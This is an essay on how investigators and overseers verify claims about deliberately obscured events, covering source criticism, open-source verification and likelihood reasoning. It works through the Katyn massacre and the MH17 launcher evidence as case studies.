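# Verifying AI claims about deliberately obscured events

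## Why obscured events are hard to verify, and the methods investigators use

People ask AI models what happened in wars, disasters and political scandals. An *overseer* is whoever decides whether to accept the answer, which may be a reader, an editor, an engineer who scores the model's answers during training, or a second AI system. An overseer can check a mathematical proof with a proof-checking program and score a quiz with an answer key. An *obscured event* is one for which no trusted key exists, because a party with an interest in what others believe has destroyed, withheld, faked or discredited evidence about it. The parties dispute its *ground truth*, meaning what actually happened.

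Obscured events are hard to verify because somebody has selected or made the evidence, often with a good idea of how investigators work. A historian who estimates the population of a medieval town from half-burnt tax rolls may be wrong by a wide margin, but nobody chose which pages burned in order to mislead the historian, and further records tend to make the estimate more accurate. With an obscured event, a further document may come from the same forger, and a file that looks just as a genuine one should is also what a skilled forger would aim to produce. The overseer therefore has to ask what each item shows, how it came to be available, and why other items never appeared.

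An AI model adds a link to this chain. The overseer usually sees only the model's summary, not the material behind it, and a summary of a planted article can read much like a summary of a sound one.

### Four ways to obscure an event

A party can destroy or withhold evidence. In Rio de Janeiro, 122 people died in a police raid on 28 October 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) reports that police body cameras were obstructed more than 250 times and that no killing appears in the footage the organisation reviewed.

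A party can obscure an event by denying its role in it. For nearly fifty years, the Soviet government denied shooting the Polish officers whose bodies lay in the Katyn forest.

A party can fabricate evidence. *Can't believe your eyes*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes a video that appeared to show a small boy rescuing a girl under fire in Syria. Viewers shared it millions of times in 2014, and leading media reported it as true, but a professional crew had filmed it in Malta.

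A party can also discredit genuine evidence. In *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), the Greek technology journalist Βλαχάκης (2026) collects cases in which people dismissed genuine videos as AI-generated, including cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Researchers call the benefit a guilty party gets from such doubt the *liar's dividend*.

Discrediting takes the least effort of these, since it needs neither a forged file nor a specific accusation. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, published in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery after riots in France on 17 October 2026, but did not identify any image. Some of the images in circulation may well have been fake, and the report does not show that Macron denied any real footage. But nobody can test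 an accusation that isn't about a specific image, and it casts some doubt on all the images.

### Checking an item: source, file and content

Investigators have a common manual for digital material, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. It covers *open-source investigation* (OSINT), which uses publicly available material such as videos, satellite images and records. The two bodies wrote it for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses whose findings might have to stand up in court.

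Investigators search for material, quickly assess what is worth collecting, then collect, preserve, verify and analyse it. They usually search again after the analysis. As a precaution, they write down what they know, what they assume and what they do not know before they start searching. It also helps to note in advance what would count as incriminating or exonerating. When they collect a file, they compute its hash, a short string derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash a year later is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since collection, but it doesn't show whether someone altered it before then.

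Verification under the Berkeley Protocol has three parts, and investigators compare the results for consistency.

In *source analysis*, investigators try to trace an item to its original author or uploader and then look at that person's record. If an account claims to report from a certain country, they check whether its other posts suggest that its owner is there. They also check who pays the source and whether the source has ties to a party in the conflict. Precise claims are preferable to vague ones because they are easier to prove or disprove, and texts from the time of the event usually deserve more trust than texts from long afterwards. If the uploader is anonymous, investigators may still be able to authenticate the item by examining the file and its content.

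In *technical analysis*, investigators examine the file itself for signs of alteration. Much of this work concerns metadata, the information a device or platform attaches to a file, such as the time of creation and sometimes the coordinates. Social media platforms often strip metadata or re-encode a video on upload, and any metadata that remains then describes the new file. The first item on Amnesty International's verification checklist, which Advocacy Assembly publishes, is whether the content is original, because investigators cannot rely on the metadata if it is not.

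In *content analysis*, investigators check details in a picture, recording or text against other sources, such as the weather on a given day, the name and rank of a commander, or a distinctive building. *Geolocation* means working out where a picture was taken by matching what is visible in it with maps and satellite images, for example a minaret, a bend in a road and a row of pylons. *Chronolocation* means working out when it was taken, for example from shadows. If an upright post of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun is arctan(h/s) above the horizon, which is 45 degrees when the post and shadow are equally long. For a known place and date, the sun is at that angle at most twice a day, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and investigators can tell which from the direction of the shadow.

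These checks work against forgers because a fake has to agree with many facts that the forger does not control, but their scope is narrow. In *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, Pérez de Acha (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes where and when someone took a picture, from fact-checking, which corroborates claims about it. Pérez de Acha gives the example of an execution site that the investigative group Bellingcat located in 2017 from satellite images and social media videos. The satellite image showed what appeared to be blood stains. Even if the location was right, the stains could have been something else, and an investigator would need a witness or someone who had analysed them to settle the question. Pérez de Acha therefore treats open-source findings as leads rather than conclusions.

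Journalists who do this work well therefore take the questions in order. In the Reuters Institute interview *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne says investigators ask first whether the event happened, then what exactly happened, and then who carried it out. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the next, but a model often answers all three in one confident sentence.

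These methods all require an item to examine. When a party has withheld evidence, investigators have to study the gaps, as Human Rights Watch did for the Rio raid. It obtained the prosecutors' file, with roughly 4,000 hours of body-camera footage. Its software lined up different officers' recordings in time, placed them on a map and searched for gunshots and signs of tampering. The researchers trained one AI model to find moments when a camera kept recording with its lens covered. The model missed an officer who picked the lock of a house, took off the camera and left it running outside for over an hour, because the camera was still capturing an image. The researchers then trained a second model to find scenes that stay the same for a long time.

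Human Rights Watch found that the gaps in the footage came during arrests, shootouts and entries into homes. Dead batteries and accidental handling would have scattered them over the day, so their timing is good evidence of concealment. It is much weaker evidence of what happened while any one lens was covered. Only 23% of the officers wore cameras, which is another reason why no killing is on film.

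Pérez de Acha thinks the Protocol is nearly useless to reporters, who cannot keep a court-grade record of who has handled every file while on a deadline. The Protocol also predates the spread of generative AI. *Call for Feedback*, from InterJust and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, which co-wrote the Protocol, now asks users where it falls short and where investigators who work with AI most need guidance. The Protocol's three-part scheme has held up better than its details probably will, partly because much of the scheme long predates the internet.

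### The historian's two tests

Historians have faced forged and self-serving evidence for as long as they have used archives. In 1824 the German historian Leopold von Ranke published a history of the Latin and Teutonic nations and a separate volume criticising its sources, which brought classical scholars' methods for studying ancient texts into history. By the end of the century there were rule books for source criticism. Bernheim (1903), in *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, distinguishes *external criticism*, which determines whether a source is admissible as historical testimony, from *internal criticism*, which follows it. Put simply, historians first check whether a source is what it claims to be, then whether its contents can be believed.

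A course text from the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German university, uses the example of a medieval papal charter. The historian first examines the parchment, ink and seal to learn whether the charter is genuine, then works out what the text says. Whether to believe a text is a separate question, and *Introduction to the Study of History*, by the French historians Langlois and Seignobos (1898), covers it most fully.

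In external criticism, historians look for anachronisms. Saint Bonaventura was born in 1221, so he cannot have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting, even if it bears his name. Forgers also slip in words, formulas or facts that did not exist at the supposed date. A lack of early references can be evidence too. If nobody quoted an alleged early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar ever to have seen it has a conviction for fraud, the charter is probably modern. A name on a document proves little by itself. A forger named Vrain-Lucas offered a French collector signed letters from Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and the collector believed they were real.

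Passing this test establishes only where a source came from. Langlois and Seignobos warn that the word "authentic" misleads people here, because they extend their respect for an authentic source to its contents. A genuine police report can contain lies. People forget more easily that a forged picture can depict something that really happened, so exposing the forgery does not refute the event.

In internal criticism, historians judge each claim separately, because a single sentence may contain both true and false ones. This guards against the temptation to sort authors into good and bad and believe everything the good ones wrote. Suppose a model writes, "The army shelled the market on Tuesday, killing forty." That sentence asserts a place, a date, a kind of weapon, a perpetrator and a number. A video may support the place but not show who the perpetrator was, and the number may come from one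 side's press office. For each claim, the historian asks what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know it.

Whether to believe a statement depends largely on whose interests it serves. Langlois and Seignobos list the usual motives for misstatement, including practical advantage, vanity, loyalty to a group and the wish to please an audience, and they place most official documents under practical advantage. They advise asking what the author expected to gain by lying, not what the investigator would have gained, and they note that a lie may serve a party, a church or a country without benefiting the person who tells it. Later manuals treat statements that damage the person making them as more credible. This is sensible, but it can fail. According to Langlois and Seignobos, Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the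 Massacre of St. Bartholomew, an act that others would have been ashamed to admit.

An account's tone is almost no evidence of whether it is true. A practised liar can sound more sincere than a hesitant witness telling the truth, and abundant exact detail mainly shows that the author can imagine it. This point was about chroniclers and orators, but it applies even more to language models, which can produce a confident, detailed account of something that never happened.

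The difficulty of verification does not justify general disbelief. Langlois and Seignobos consider extreme distrust nearly as harmful as extreme credulity. Their example is Jean Hardouin, a scholar who decided that medieval monks had written the works of Vergil and Horace. An overseer who rejects every item that might be fake makes the same error, and also benefits whoever spread the doubt, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

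### Provenance and the independence of sources

*Provenance* is the record of where an item came from, who has held it and how it was changed. Several other parts of verification depend on it. An investigator cannot weigh a source's interest without knowing who the source is. Investigators can expose an old video reposted with a new caption by finding the earlier upload. Only provenance analysis can show that several items come from the same original.

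The earliest history of material from the internet is usually missing. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center recommend the phrase "first copy found online" over "first copy online", because an earlier copy may have vanished or passed through emails and private messaging groups before anyone posted it. Content credentials, signed data attached to a file that states its origin and edits, can supply some of that history, but their absence should not count for much. A contributor to Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo*, a discussion of deepfakes in court, points out that people who cannot afford a $9,000 camera are less likely to be believed when their evidence is authentic. The discussion also warns that lawyers could prime juries to distrust any image without credentials.

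Provenance matters most when sources agree. *Independence of sources* means that two sources did not get their account from each other or from a common origin. Langlois and Seignobos describe three chroniclers who agree about an event. If two of them copied the third, there is only one attestation. Historians detect copying the way examiners detect cheating, by looking for shared mistakes, since two people who describe the same event independently will not make the same mistakes in the same places. Scholars use patterns of shared wording and error to draw up family trees of documents, and sometimes to reconstruct a lost original from the pieces that survive in its descendants.

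Two accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are far stronger evidence for those points than two that give the same details in the same order, which probably have a common source. Langlois and Seignobos hold that historians should not treat agreement between accounts as conclusive until someone has shown that the accounts are independent.

The rule assumes that "errors are personal and tend to diverge," while correct observations converge on the same reality. That premise is unsafe for obscured events, because a ministry that briefs twenty officials, or a propaganda office that runs fifty websites, produces errors that agree by design. The two historians partly allowed for this by counting observations as certainly independent only when different authors, from different groups and under different conditions, recorded them in different documents. They thought such cases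 were rare outside modern history.

Investigators look for sources that the same person or group is unlikely to have corrupted. Charles Adeogun-Phillips, a former lead genocide prosecutor at the international tribunal for Rwanda, argues in *How to Investigate Atrocities*, a masterclass from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that the most powerful evidence combines digital and human sources. A witness may misremember and a video may be fabricated, but these failures seldom have the same cause.

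### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Historical criticism ends, in the words of Langlois and Seignobos, in "chances for or against" a statement. Probability theory gives those chances a form. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

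Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a government would issue the same denial whether guilty or innocent, that denial has a ratio close to 1, however firm its wording.

In this example with invented figures, a video appears that seems to show an attack on a village. If the attack took place, the probability that such a video would surface is 0.6, since somebody would probably have filmed it. If there was no attack, the probability is 0.02, which allows for honest mistakes such as mislabeled footage of another village. Such a video is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30 times as likely to surface if the attack took place. An overseer who began at even odds is now at 30 to 1, a probability of 30/31, or about 97%.

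Now add a party that would like the world to believe in the attack, and suppose that it would fake such a video with probability 0.3 if nothing had happened. A video can then surface in the absence of an attack either through an honest mistake (0.02) or, in the remaining 0.98 of cases, through forgery:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314

The ratio falls to 0.6 ÷ 0.314, or about 1.9, so the overseer who began at even odds ends at 66%. The video is the same, but a different account of how it might have come to exist has removed most of its value as evidence.

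Nobody can measure the 0.3 probability of faking, which is a fair reason not to take the result literally. But the arithmetic does show how much the result depends on that figure. With a faking probability of 0.05, the ratio would be 8.7 and the final probability 90%. Investigating whether anyone had the motive, means and time to forge the item may therefore change the conclusion more than examining the footage closely again.

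It also shows how much a verification check contributes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the video contains a detail nobody had published when it appeared, such as the position of a new crater that later satellite images confirm. Suppose also that a genuine video would pass this test nine times in ten and any other video once in ten. The test then has a ratio of 9, which combines with the earlier ratio to give about 17, and the probability climbs back to just under 95%. If the forger had private access to the same satellite images and built the fake around them, fakes would pass about as often as genuine videos, and the test would be useless. The value of a check therefore depends on how hard it is for a forger to pass, which may change once forgers know about it.

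Suppose, finally, that ten news sites report the attack, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the reports were independent, their ratios would multiply to more than 600, and even odds would become a probability above 99.8%. But if one site published first and the other nine copied it without checking, the probability of seeing all ten reports is the probability of the first report times the probability that nine sites copy it. Sites that copy without checking are equally likely to copy a true story or a false one, so the copying term cancels out of the ratio. The ratio therefore stays at 1.9 and the probability at 66%, however many sites copy the report.

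## Katyn: a false official account and the archives that overturned it

In April and May 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet security police, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners. About 4,400 of them were buried in mass graves in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in western Russia, and the whole operation is named after the forest. The Soviet government blamed Germany until 1990, and documents released in 1992 settled the matter. Historians can therefore check earlier reasoning against a known answer, which is also why denied historical events are useful for testing AI models. A *judge* here is an overseer who decides between competing claims after hearing arguments or seeing evidence. A careful judge of the Katyn case would have held different degrees of confidence in 1944, 1952 and 1992.

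### Two governments accuse each other

The Red Army took the prisoners after it invaded eastern Poland in September 1939. The NKVD put about 15,000 of them in camps at Kozelsk, Starobelsk and Ostashkov. They were mainly army officers and policemen, and many of the officers were reservists who worked as doctors, lawyers or teachers in peacetime. In spring 1940 the guards let them believe they were going home and took them away in batches. About 400, whom the NKVD sent to another camp, survived.

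Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and captured Smolensk the next month. Most of the argument about Katyn was therefore about whether the men in the forest died in spring 1940, when only the NKVD could have shot them, or in autumn 1941, when only the Germans could have.

After the German attack, the Soviet government and the Polish government in exile became allies, and General Władysław Anders began looking for officers to lead a new Polish army. He later described the search to Ray Madden's committee in the U.S. House of Representatives, which issued *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (1952) as its interim report. In December 1941, Stalin suggested to him that the missing men had escaped to Manchuria. No Soviet official ever told him that the Germans might have captured them, although Smolensk had been in German hands for months.

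German radio announced the graves on 13 April 1943. Moscow first said that the Germans had dug up an archaeological site, then said that they had captured the Poles in 1941 and murdered them. When the Polish government asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate, Moscow broke off relations with the Polish government. The Red Army retook Smolensk that September. In January 1944, the Soviet Special Commission (1944), led by the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko, reported that the Poles had been building roads west of Smolensk when the Germans arrived, and that a German unit shot them in autumn 1941.

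### Papers, letters and boots

The latest papers that the German teams took from the bodies dated from spring 1940. Major Adam Solski's diary ends on 9 April, just after guards in a wood took his watch and wedding ring. These papers would have been almost enough to date the killings if a neutral team had found them. But the Germans had held the forest since 1941, and the Soviet commission accused them of removing everything dated after April 1940 from the pockets and adding papers of their own.

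Two witnesses gave the Madden committee reasons to doubt this accusation, in statements that were not available to someone judging the case in 1944. Ferdinand Goetel, who visited the graves for the Polish Red Cross, said that the German lieutenant in charge of visitors asked him why the name Kozelsk appeared on so many of the cards, and wrote down his answer. Someone who had sorted or planted the papers should have known why. Edward Miloslavich, a pathologist from Croatia, described bodies stuck together so tightly that two labourers needed nearly an hour to free one. It is hard to see how anyone could have searched thousands of bodies and left them stuck together like that.

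The Soviet commission found nine papers with later dates, from September 1940 to June 1941, on six of the 925 bodies it examined. Five of the papers were receipts from Soviet camp officials. A sixth was a letter from a woman in Warsaw to the prisoner-of-war office in Moscow, asking where her husband was. Soviet officials had therefore issued or handled most of these papers, and they had controlled the graves for almost four months before the examination. In *Stalin's Killing Field*, a history for the CIA's in-house journal, Fischer says the commission's exhibits were planted. Even without knowing that, a judge could see that the nine papers were about as likely to turn up if Soviet officials had planted them clumsily as if the Germans had searched the bodies incompletely.

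Each accused party thus had sole control of its own exhibits, so a judge needed evidence that neither had handled. The prisoners' families had some, because letters from the three camps reached Poland until spring 1940 and then stopped. The best proof that they stopped is in the U.S. Department of State's *The Katyn Mass Graves* (1951), an intelligence report. On 18 March 1941 the Polish Red Cross in Warsaw told the Red Cross in Geneva that the letters had suddenly stopped, and that a few had come through again from November 1940, apparently from the survivors. It reported this two years before the Germans announced the graves, when there was nothing yet to gain from inventing it.

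According to the Soviet account, the missing men stayed alive in Soviet camps for more than a year after their letters stopped. If each of 4,400 men had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a letter home in that time, the probability that none succeeded would be 0.999^4400, or about 1%. This calculation assumes that each man's chance was independent, but a ban on mail would have stopped every letter at once. NKVD records later showed that there was an embargo on mail. But the Soviet commission did not cite a ban to explain the silence, and one of its nine papers was a postcard postmarked October 1940, which implies that mail was still reaching the prisoners. The survivors could also write home.

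The order of the bodies was also hard to fake. Colonel Jerzy Grobicki, who had been at Kozelsk, read the list of names that the Germans published during the exhumation and noticed that the bodies were being found in the same groups in which the men had left the camp. Men who had spent a year in labour camps after leaving Kozelsk would be very unlikely to be buried in those groups.

The clothes were more ambiguous evidence. Many of the dead wore overcoats or winter underwear, which the Madden committee thought incompatible with a shooting in August or September 1941. That reasoning is fair, but the Soviet commission dated the killings from September to December. None of its witnesses, however, spoke of anything later than September. Henry Cassidy, an American correspondent, testified that reporters had pointed out the inconsistency and that Soviet officials then held back the report for a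 couple of days. He supposed they did so to rewrite it.

The condition of the victims' uniforms and boots was better evidence. In May 1943 the Germans forced two captured American officers, Donald Stewart and John Van Vliet, to visit the graves. Both noticed that the uniforms and boots were barely worn, though the victims had supposedly been building roads for a year. The two officers knew from their own captivity how quickly clothes wore out. "I hated the Germans, I didn't want to believe them," Van Vliet wrote, but he concluded that the Soviets had killed the men.

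### Trees, decay and German cartridges

In April 1943, a German police witness named Voss described the young pines that someone had planted over the graves, in testimony that All World Wars' *Katyn Files* reproduces. The trees were good evidence that someone had tried to hide the graves. They could also help to date the graves, since a pine transplanted in spring 1940 would have had three years to settle by 1943, while one transplanted in autumn 1941 would have had less than two. But telling the difference would have required a forester, and the Germans decided who examined the trees.

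Aerial photographs later showed more accurately when the ground was disturbed. In 1981 the CIA analyst Robert Poirier studied pictures from 17 German reconnaissance flights between 1941 and 1944. According to Fischer, the pictures show that the ground at the graves changed before the Germans arrived and not while they were there. The pilots photographed the area for military reasons, which makes tampering unlikely. Some later pictures show the NKVD bulldozing graves and removing bodies.

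The medical evidence was less decisive than one would expect from so many doctors. Twelve experts selected by the Germans signed a statement that the men died in spring 1940. They relied partly on mineral growths inside the skulls, which the Hungarian professor Ferenc Orsós took as a sign of at least three years in the ground. When the Madden committee asked the Italian member, Vincenzo Palmieri, if he agreed, he said yes, based on Orsós's research, so the signatures were not independent opinions on that point. The Soviet experts estimated that the bodies had been buried for about two years because the tissue was in good condition, but they conceded that the soil must have affected it. The two proposed dates of death were only about eighteen months apart, so it was hard to choose between them based on decay alone.

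The only physical evidence that pointed to the wrong culprit was the cartridges, which were made by a German firm, Gustav Genschow & Co. To use invented figures, a judge might think that German killers would have used German ammunition 95% of the time and the NKVD only 5% of the time. The cartridges would then have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of German guilt. In 1952, however, the head of the firm testified that it had exported such ammunition to eastern Europe and that the cartridges fitted many makes of pistol. If the judge then raises the NKVD figure to 40%, the ratio falls to about 2.4. It would have been a mistake to infer the killers' nationality from the country of manufacture alone.

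### Witnesses who changed their accounts

Under German occupation, Parfen Kiselev, a farmer who lived near the graves, and Matvei Zakharov, a former railway worker, signed statements blaming the NKVD. After the Red Army returned, both told the Soviet commission that the Germans had forced them to sign. Zakharov said they had beaten him until he signed. Kiselev said he had signed under threat of death, and that they had later beaten him in prison until he agreed to repeat the statement in public. Both men may well have been telling the truth about the beatings. But they were speaking to officials of the other accused government, and a frightened witness would probably have retracted no matter who had shot the Poles. The retractions therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, as did the original statements. Two of the twelve doctors, Markov and Hájek, also distanced themselves from the German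 findings once they lived under Communist governments, while the five who testified in 1952 stood by the findings.

A judge could learn more from the facts that witnesses on both sides accepted. Railway staff told the Soviet commission that Polish prisoners had arrived at Gnezdovo, the station nearest the forest, in spring 1940. Their account matched Solski's diary and messages that prisoners had scratched inside the railway carriages. It also meant that when Soviet officials were telling Anders in 1941 that they had no idea where to look, they knew where to start.

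The commission's account of how the Germans tampered with the graves had a simpler fault, which was that its dates contradicted each other. Its main source was a woman who said she met an escaped Soviet prisoner in March 1943 and heard from him how the Germans had finished the work in early April.

### A hostile source that told the truth

The first accurate account of who did the killing came from Nazi Germany, which used it as propaganda to split the Allies and would have accused the Soviets whether or not they were guilty. So the accusation itself was almost worthless as evidence. But many people went further and took it as a reason to believe the Soviets were innocent. Time reported in 1952 that many non-Communists had dismissed the charge as Nazi propaganda.

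The German account was not entirely true, which is why historians test each claim in a source separately, a practice called internal criticism. German radio reported 10,000 murdered officers, and the Germans later raised the figure to 11,000. The Polish Red Cross exhumed 4,143 bodies and found about 110 more. The Soviet commission also reported 11,000, and its experts probably copied the German figure instead of counting. Józef Mackiewicz, a Polish writer who had seen the exhumation, pointed out that the higher figure was also useful to the Soviets, because with a figure of 4,000 they would have had to explain where the other missing prisoners were.

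Germany's invitation to the Red Cross was somewhat better evidence than its broadcasts, since a guilty government has more to fear from outside experts than an innocent one. Hitler personally ordered the invitation. But the Red Cross would act only if the German, Polish and Soviet governments all took part, so the Germans may have expected the inquiry would never happen.

Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, showed how much a careful judge could infer at the time. In a despatch of 24 May 1943, which Katyn Files reproduces, he wrote that the reports from the graves would normally be "highly suspect" because the Germans had arranged the visits. He therefore began with the missing letters and the contradictory Soviet answers. His weakest argument was that the German army rarely murdered prisoners of war, because he had just said that it had committed innumerable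 brutalities. He concluded that the evidence cast serious doubt on the Soviet denials, and said he was inclined to believe that the NKVD had carried out the killings.

The Soviet report of January 1944 should not have changed that view much. It cited about 100 witnesses and made one sound argument, which was that German forces had shot many other people in the region in the same way. It did not explain the letters. Someone with O'Malley's information could reasonably have put the probability of Soviet guilt at around 85%. A newspaper reader, who had little beyond the two governments' statements, had reason to lean only slightly one way.

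### Official silence, and the hearings of 1952

The Allied governments had practical reasons not to pursue the question. Winston Churchill told President Franklin Roosevelt in April 1943 that he had persuaded the Poles to "shift the argument from the dead to the living". Roosevelt's envoy George Earle investigated in 1944 and blamed the Soviets, but Roosevelt forbade him to publish. Van Vliet wrote a report in 1945, but the army's intelligence chief suppressed it, later explaining that America still needed Soviet help against Japan. The Madden committee found in its final report that the administration had kept the crime from the public out of military necessity, according to The Moscow Times (2012). In 1973, the British Foreign Office's historical adviser wrote a memorandum on his department's reaction to Katyn, and the office published it thirty years later (Butler, 2003).

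At the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, Soviet prosecutors charged Germany with the massacre, and in July 1946 the judges heard three witnesses from each side. The Soviet commission had named a Lieutenant Colonel "Arnes" as the commander of the killers. Friedrich Ahrens, the officer it meant, testified that he had reached Katyn only in November 1941, and that his unit was a signals regiment, not the construction battalion in the Soviet report. The prosecutors left Katyn out of their closing speech, and the tribunal made no ruling on it. In 1972 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, nevertheless instructed the Soviet ambassador in London to say that the tribunal had found the Germans guilty of the massacre.

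In 1950, an overseer who scored answers against official statements would have marked the true answer wrong. Counting how many governments accepted the Soviet account would not have helped, because they were repeating or tolerating the findings of one commission.

The Madden committee heard 81 witnesses and studied 183 exhibits. East Carolina University's *Congress Investigates the Katyn Forest Massacre* (2015) puts the published hearings at 2,362 pages. The committee unanimously found the NKVD guilty beyond reasonable doubt. The committee also had political motives, since the Korean War was under way, 1952 was an election year, and both parties wanted Polish-American votes. Anyone assessing the verdict therefore had to examine the testimony behind it. That testimony was strong because it came from camp survivors, American officers, German soldiers and doctors from five countries, who had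 no common reason to lie.

The committee also made mistakes. It claimed that there was not even remote circumstantial evidence against any other country, despite the German cartridges. It gave weight to reports that the Ostashkov prisoners had drowned in the White Sea, but the NKVD had shot them and buried them at Mednoye, near Tver. It also believed a masked witness, "John Doe", who said he had watched Soviet soldiers shoot 200 Poles in early November, although the archives date the Katyn killings to April and May. He mentioned details that Polish investigators had not published, such as sawdust in the victims' mouths, and other witnesses confirmed these details. But people who saw the bodies in 1943 had known about the sawdust for years, so he could have heard about it.

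By the end of 1952, a judge could have been about 98% sure that the NKVD shot the men in the Katyn graves. The prisoners from the other two camps were very likely dead too, but nobody could say where they were buried. No available document showed who had given the order.

### What the archives added

Gregory's *Scurrilous Provocation* traces the concealment through the Communist Party's secret file. In March 1959 the KGB's head, Alexander Shelepin, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the NKVD had shot 21,857 people, and advised him to destroy the records in case the secret got out, but Khrushchev did not. As late as 1988, the Politburo under Mikhail Gorbachev was planning a memorial to the Poles killed at Katyn by "Hitlerites".

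Soviet historians undermined the official account without seeing the execution order. In other archives they found records of the prisoner transports, orders stopping the mail and lists of men who had left the camps. In February 1990 an official warned Gorbachev that nobody would now believe that the archives held nothing. Gorbachev admitted NKVD responsibility that year, but he blamed the police chief Lavrenty Beria and Beria's deputy, and left out the Politburo. The admission damaged the government that made it, and what it conceded was credible, but this was roughly what the government could no longer deny.

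In September 1992, a Russian commission opened a sealed envelope in the presidential archive, the head of Russia's archives later told the Kyiv Post. It contained a memorandum from Beria to Stalin (Beria, 1940, in *Order for the Katyn Massacre*). Beria called the prisoners "sworn enemies of Soviet authority" and proposed shooting the roughly 14,700 men in the camps and, according to Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), another 11,000 from prisons in western Ukraine and Belarus. Stalin and three other Politburo members signed the memorandum, and a clerk noted the votes of two more. The envelope also contained the Politburo's decision of 5 March 1940. President Boris Yeltsin gave copies to Poland in October 1992.

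These papers also had to be authenticated. Yeltsin used their release to attack Gorbachev, his political rival, so it was not simply a confession against interest. A book on sale in the Russian parliament in 1996 still blamed the Germans. But a forger would have had to match the transport records that other historians had already found, the survivors' accounts and the graves near Kharkiv and Mednoye. After 1992 it was no longer reasonable to doubt who ordered the killings, and a judge could put the probability of Soviet guilt above 99.9%.

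Some smaller questions stayed open. A Times Higher Education review of a large collection of the documents noted that historians can only guess why Stalin had the men shot rather than sent to labour camps. It is also uncertain where all the Kozelsk prisoners died. Some may have died at the edge of the graves, but later evidence suggests that the NKVD shot many of the prisoners in a cellar and a slaughterhouse in Smolensk.

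## Flight MH17: public evidence against a state's changing accounts

At about 16:20 local time on 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 283 passengers and 15 crew. The airliner was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur over an area where the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR), a Russian-backed separatist force, was fighting the Ukrainian army.

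At Katyn, the two accused governments had controlled the graves in turn, but in eastern Ukraine several residents used their phones to photograph or film a missile launcher on the road that morning. They did so hours before the crash, when nobody yet had a reason to lie about it. The launcher was a Buk, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and four anti-aircraft missiles. Russia and Ukraine both had Buks, so to identify who had used this one, investigators had to find out whose it was and where it had fired from.

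A Joint Investigation Team (JIT) of investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine conducted the criminal investigation. The investigative group Bellingcat worked on the same question in public, and anyone can follow its full reasoning for a few of the images.

### One photograph of the launcher

On 19 October 2017 the JIT published a photograph of a Buk on a red low-loader trailer, partly hidden by a blue van. The JIT said the picture was "probably" taken on 17 July 2014 in Makiivka, a town just east of Donetsk.

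Investigators normally look first for the earliest upload, but the public had none to examine here because the JIT released the picture more than three years after the crash. Upload times can also mislead. The Russian government argued that a video of the launcher in the town of Snizhne was fake because YouTube dated it to 16 July, the day before the crash. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech day 1* (2021), Google confirmed that a programming error had caused the wrong date. The prosecutors made a similar mistake. They first wrote that someone had tweeted a photograph from Snizhne on the afternoon of 17 July, because Twitter showed the time as 14:27. That was American time, and in Ukraine it was 00:27 on 18 July. The difference mattered because a picture posted before the crash would have been much harder to explain as a forgery than one posted eight hours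 after it.

The JIT had guessed the wrong town for the photograph. Volunteers found where the photographer had stood by starting from an old post on the Russian social network VK. Bellingcat's *New MH17 Photograph Geolocated to Donetsk* (2017) reproduces the post. On the morning of 17 July 2014, a resident wrote that a Buk had stopped at 09:15 where Illicha Avenue meets Shakhtostroiteley Boulevard in Donetsk, and that fighters had got out of their cars and were blocking the two left lanes. The volunteers compared the photograph with Google Street View pictures of that corner from 2011. Both showed the same two trees, a small rock beside one of them, the same notches in the kerb and the same type of gate, which is visible under the trailer. One volunteer noticed that the path there runs well below the kerb, which explained why the camera was so low. The next day, people in Donetsk took new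 photographs from the same spot, and these matched too. Many streets have a gate like that, but another corner is very unlikely to have the same trees, rock and notches in the same arrangement.

The Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI) estimated the time from the shadows, which were consistent with 17 July between 08:48 and 09:32. Between those times on that date, the sun in Donetsk climbs from about 38 to 45 degrees above the horizon, so the shadow of a one-metre post shrinks from about 1.3 metres to 1 metre. The shadows could not establish the date, because they would be nearly the same in a photograph from about 26 May, which is as long before the summer solstice as 17 July is after it.

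Markings and wheels helped identify the vehicle, even though it was a mass-produced weapon. Bellingcat's *JIT Publishes New Photograph of Buk 332 from Day of MH17 Downing* (2017) compares the photograph with a video from Stary Oskol, a city in Russia. The remains of painted-over digits match in shape and position, as do a cargo code, a centre-of-gravity mark and the pattern of spoked wheels. Other vehicles of that size could carry the same cargo code, so it is weak evidence. The remains of the digits are much stronger evidence, because a second launcher would be unlikely to have paint missing in the same places.

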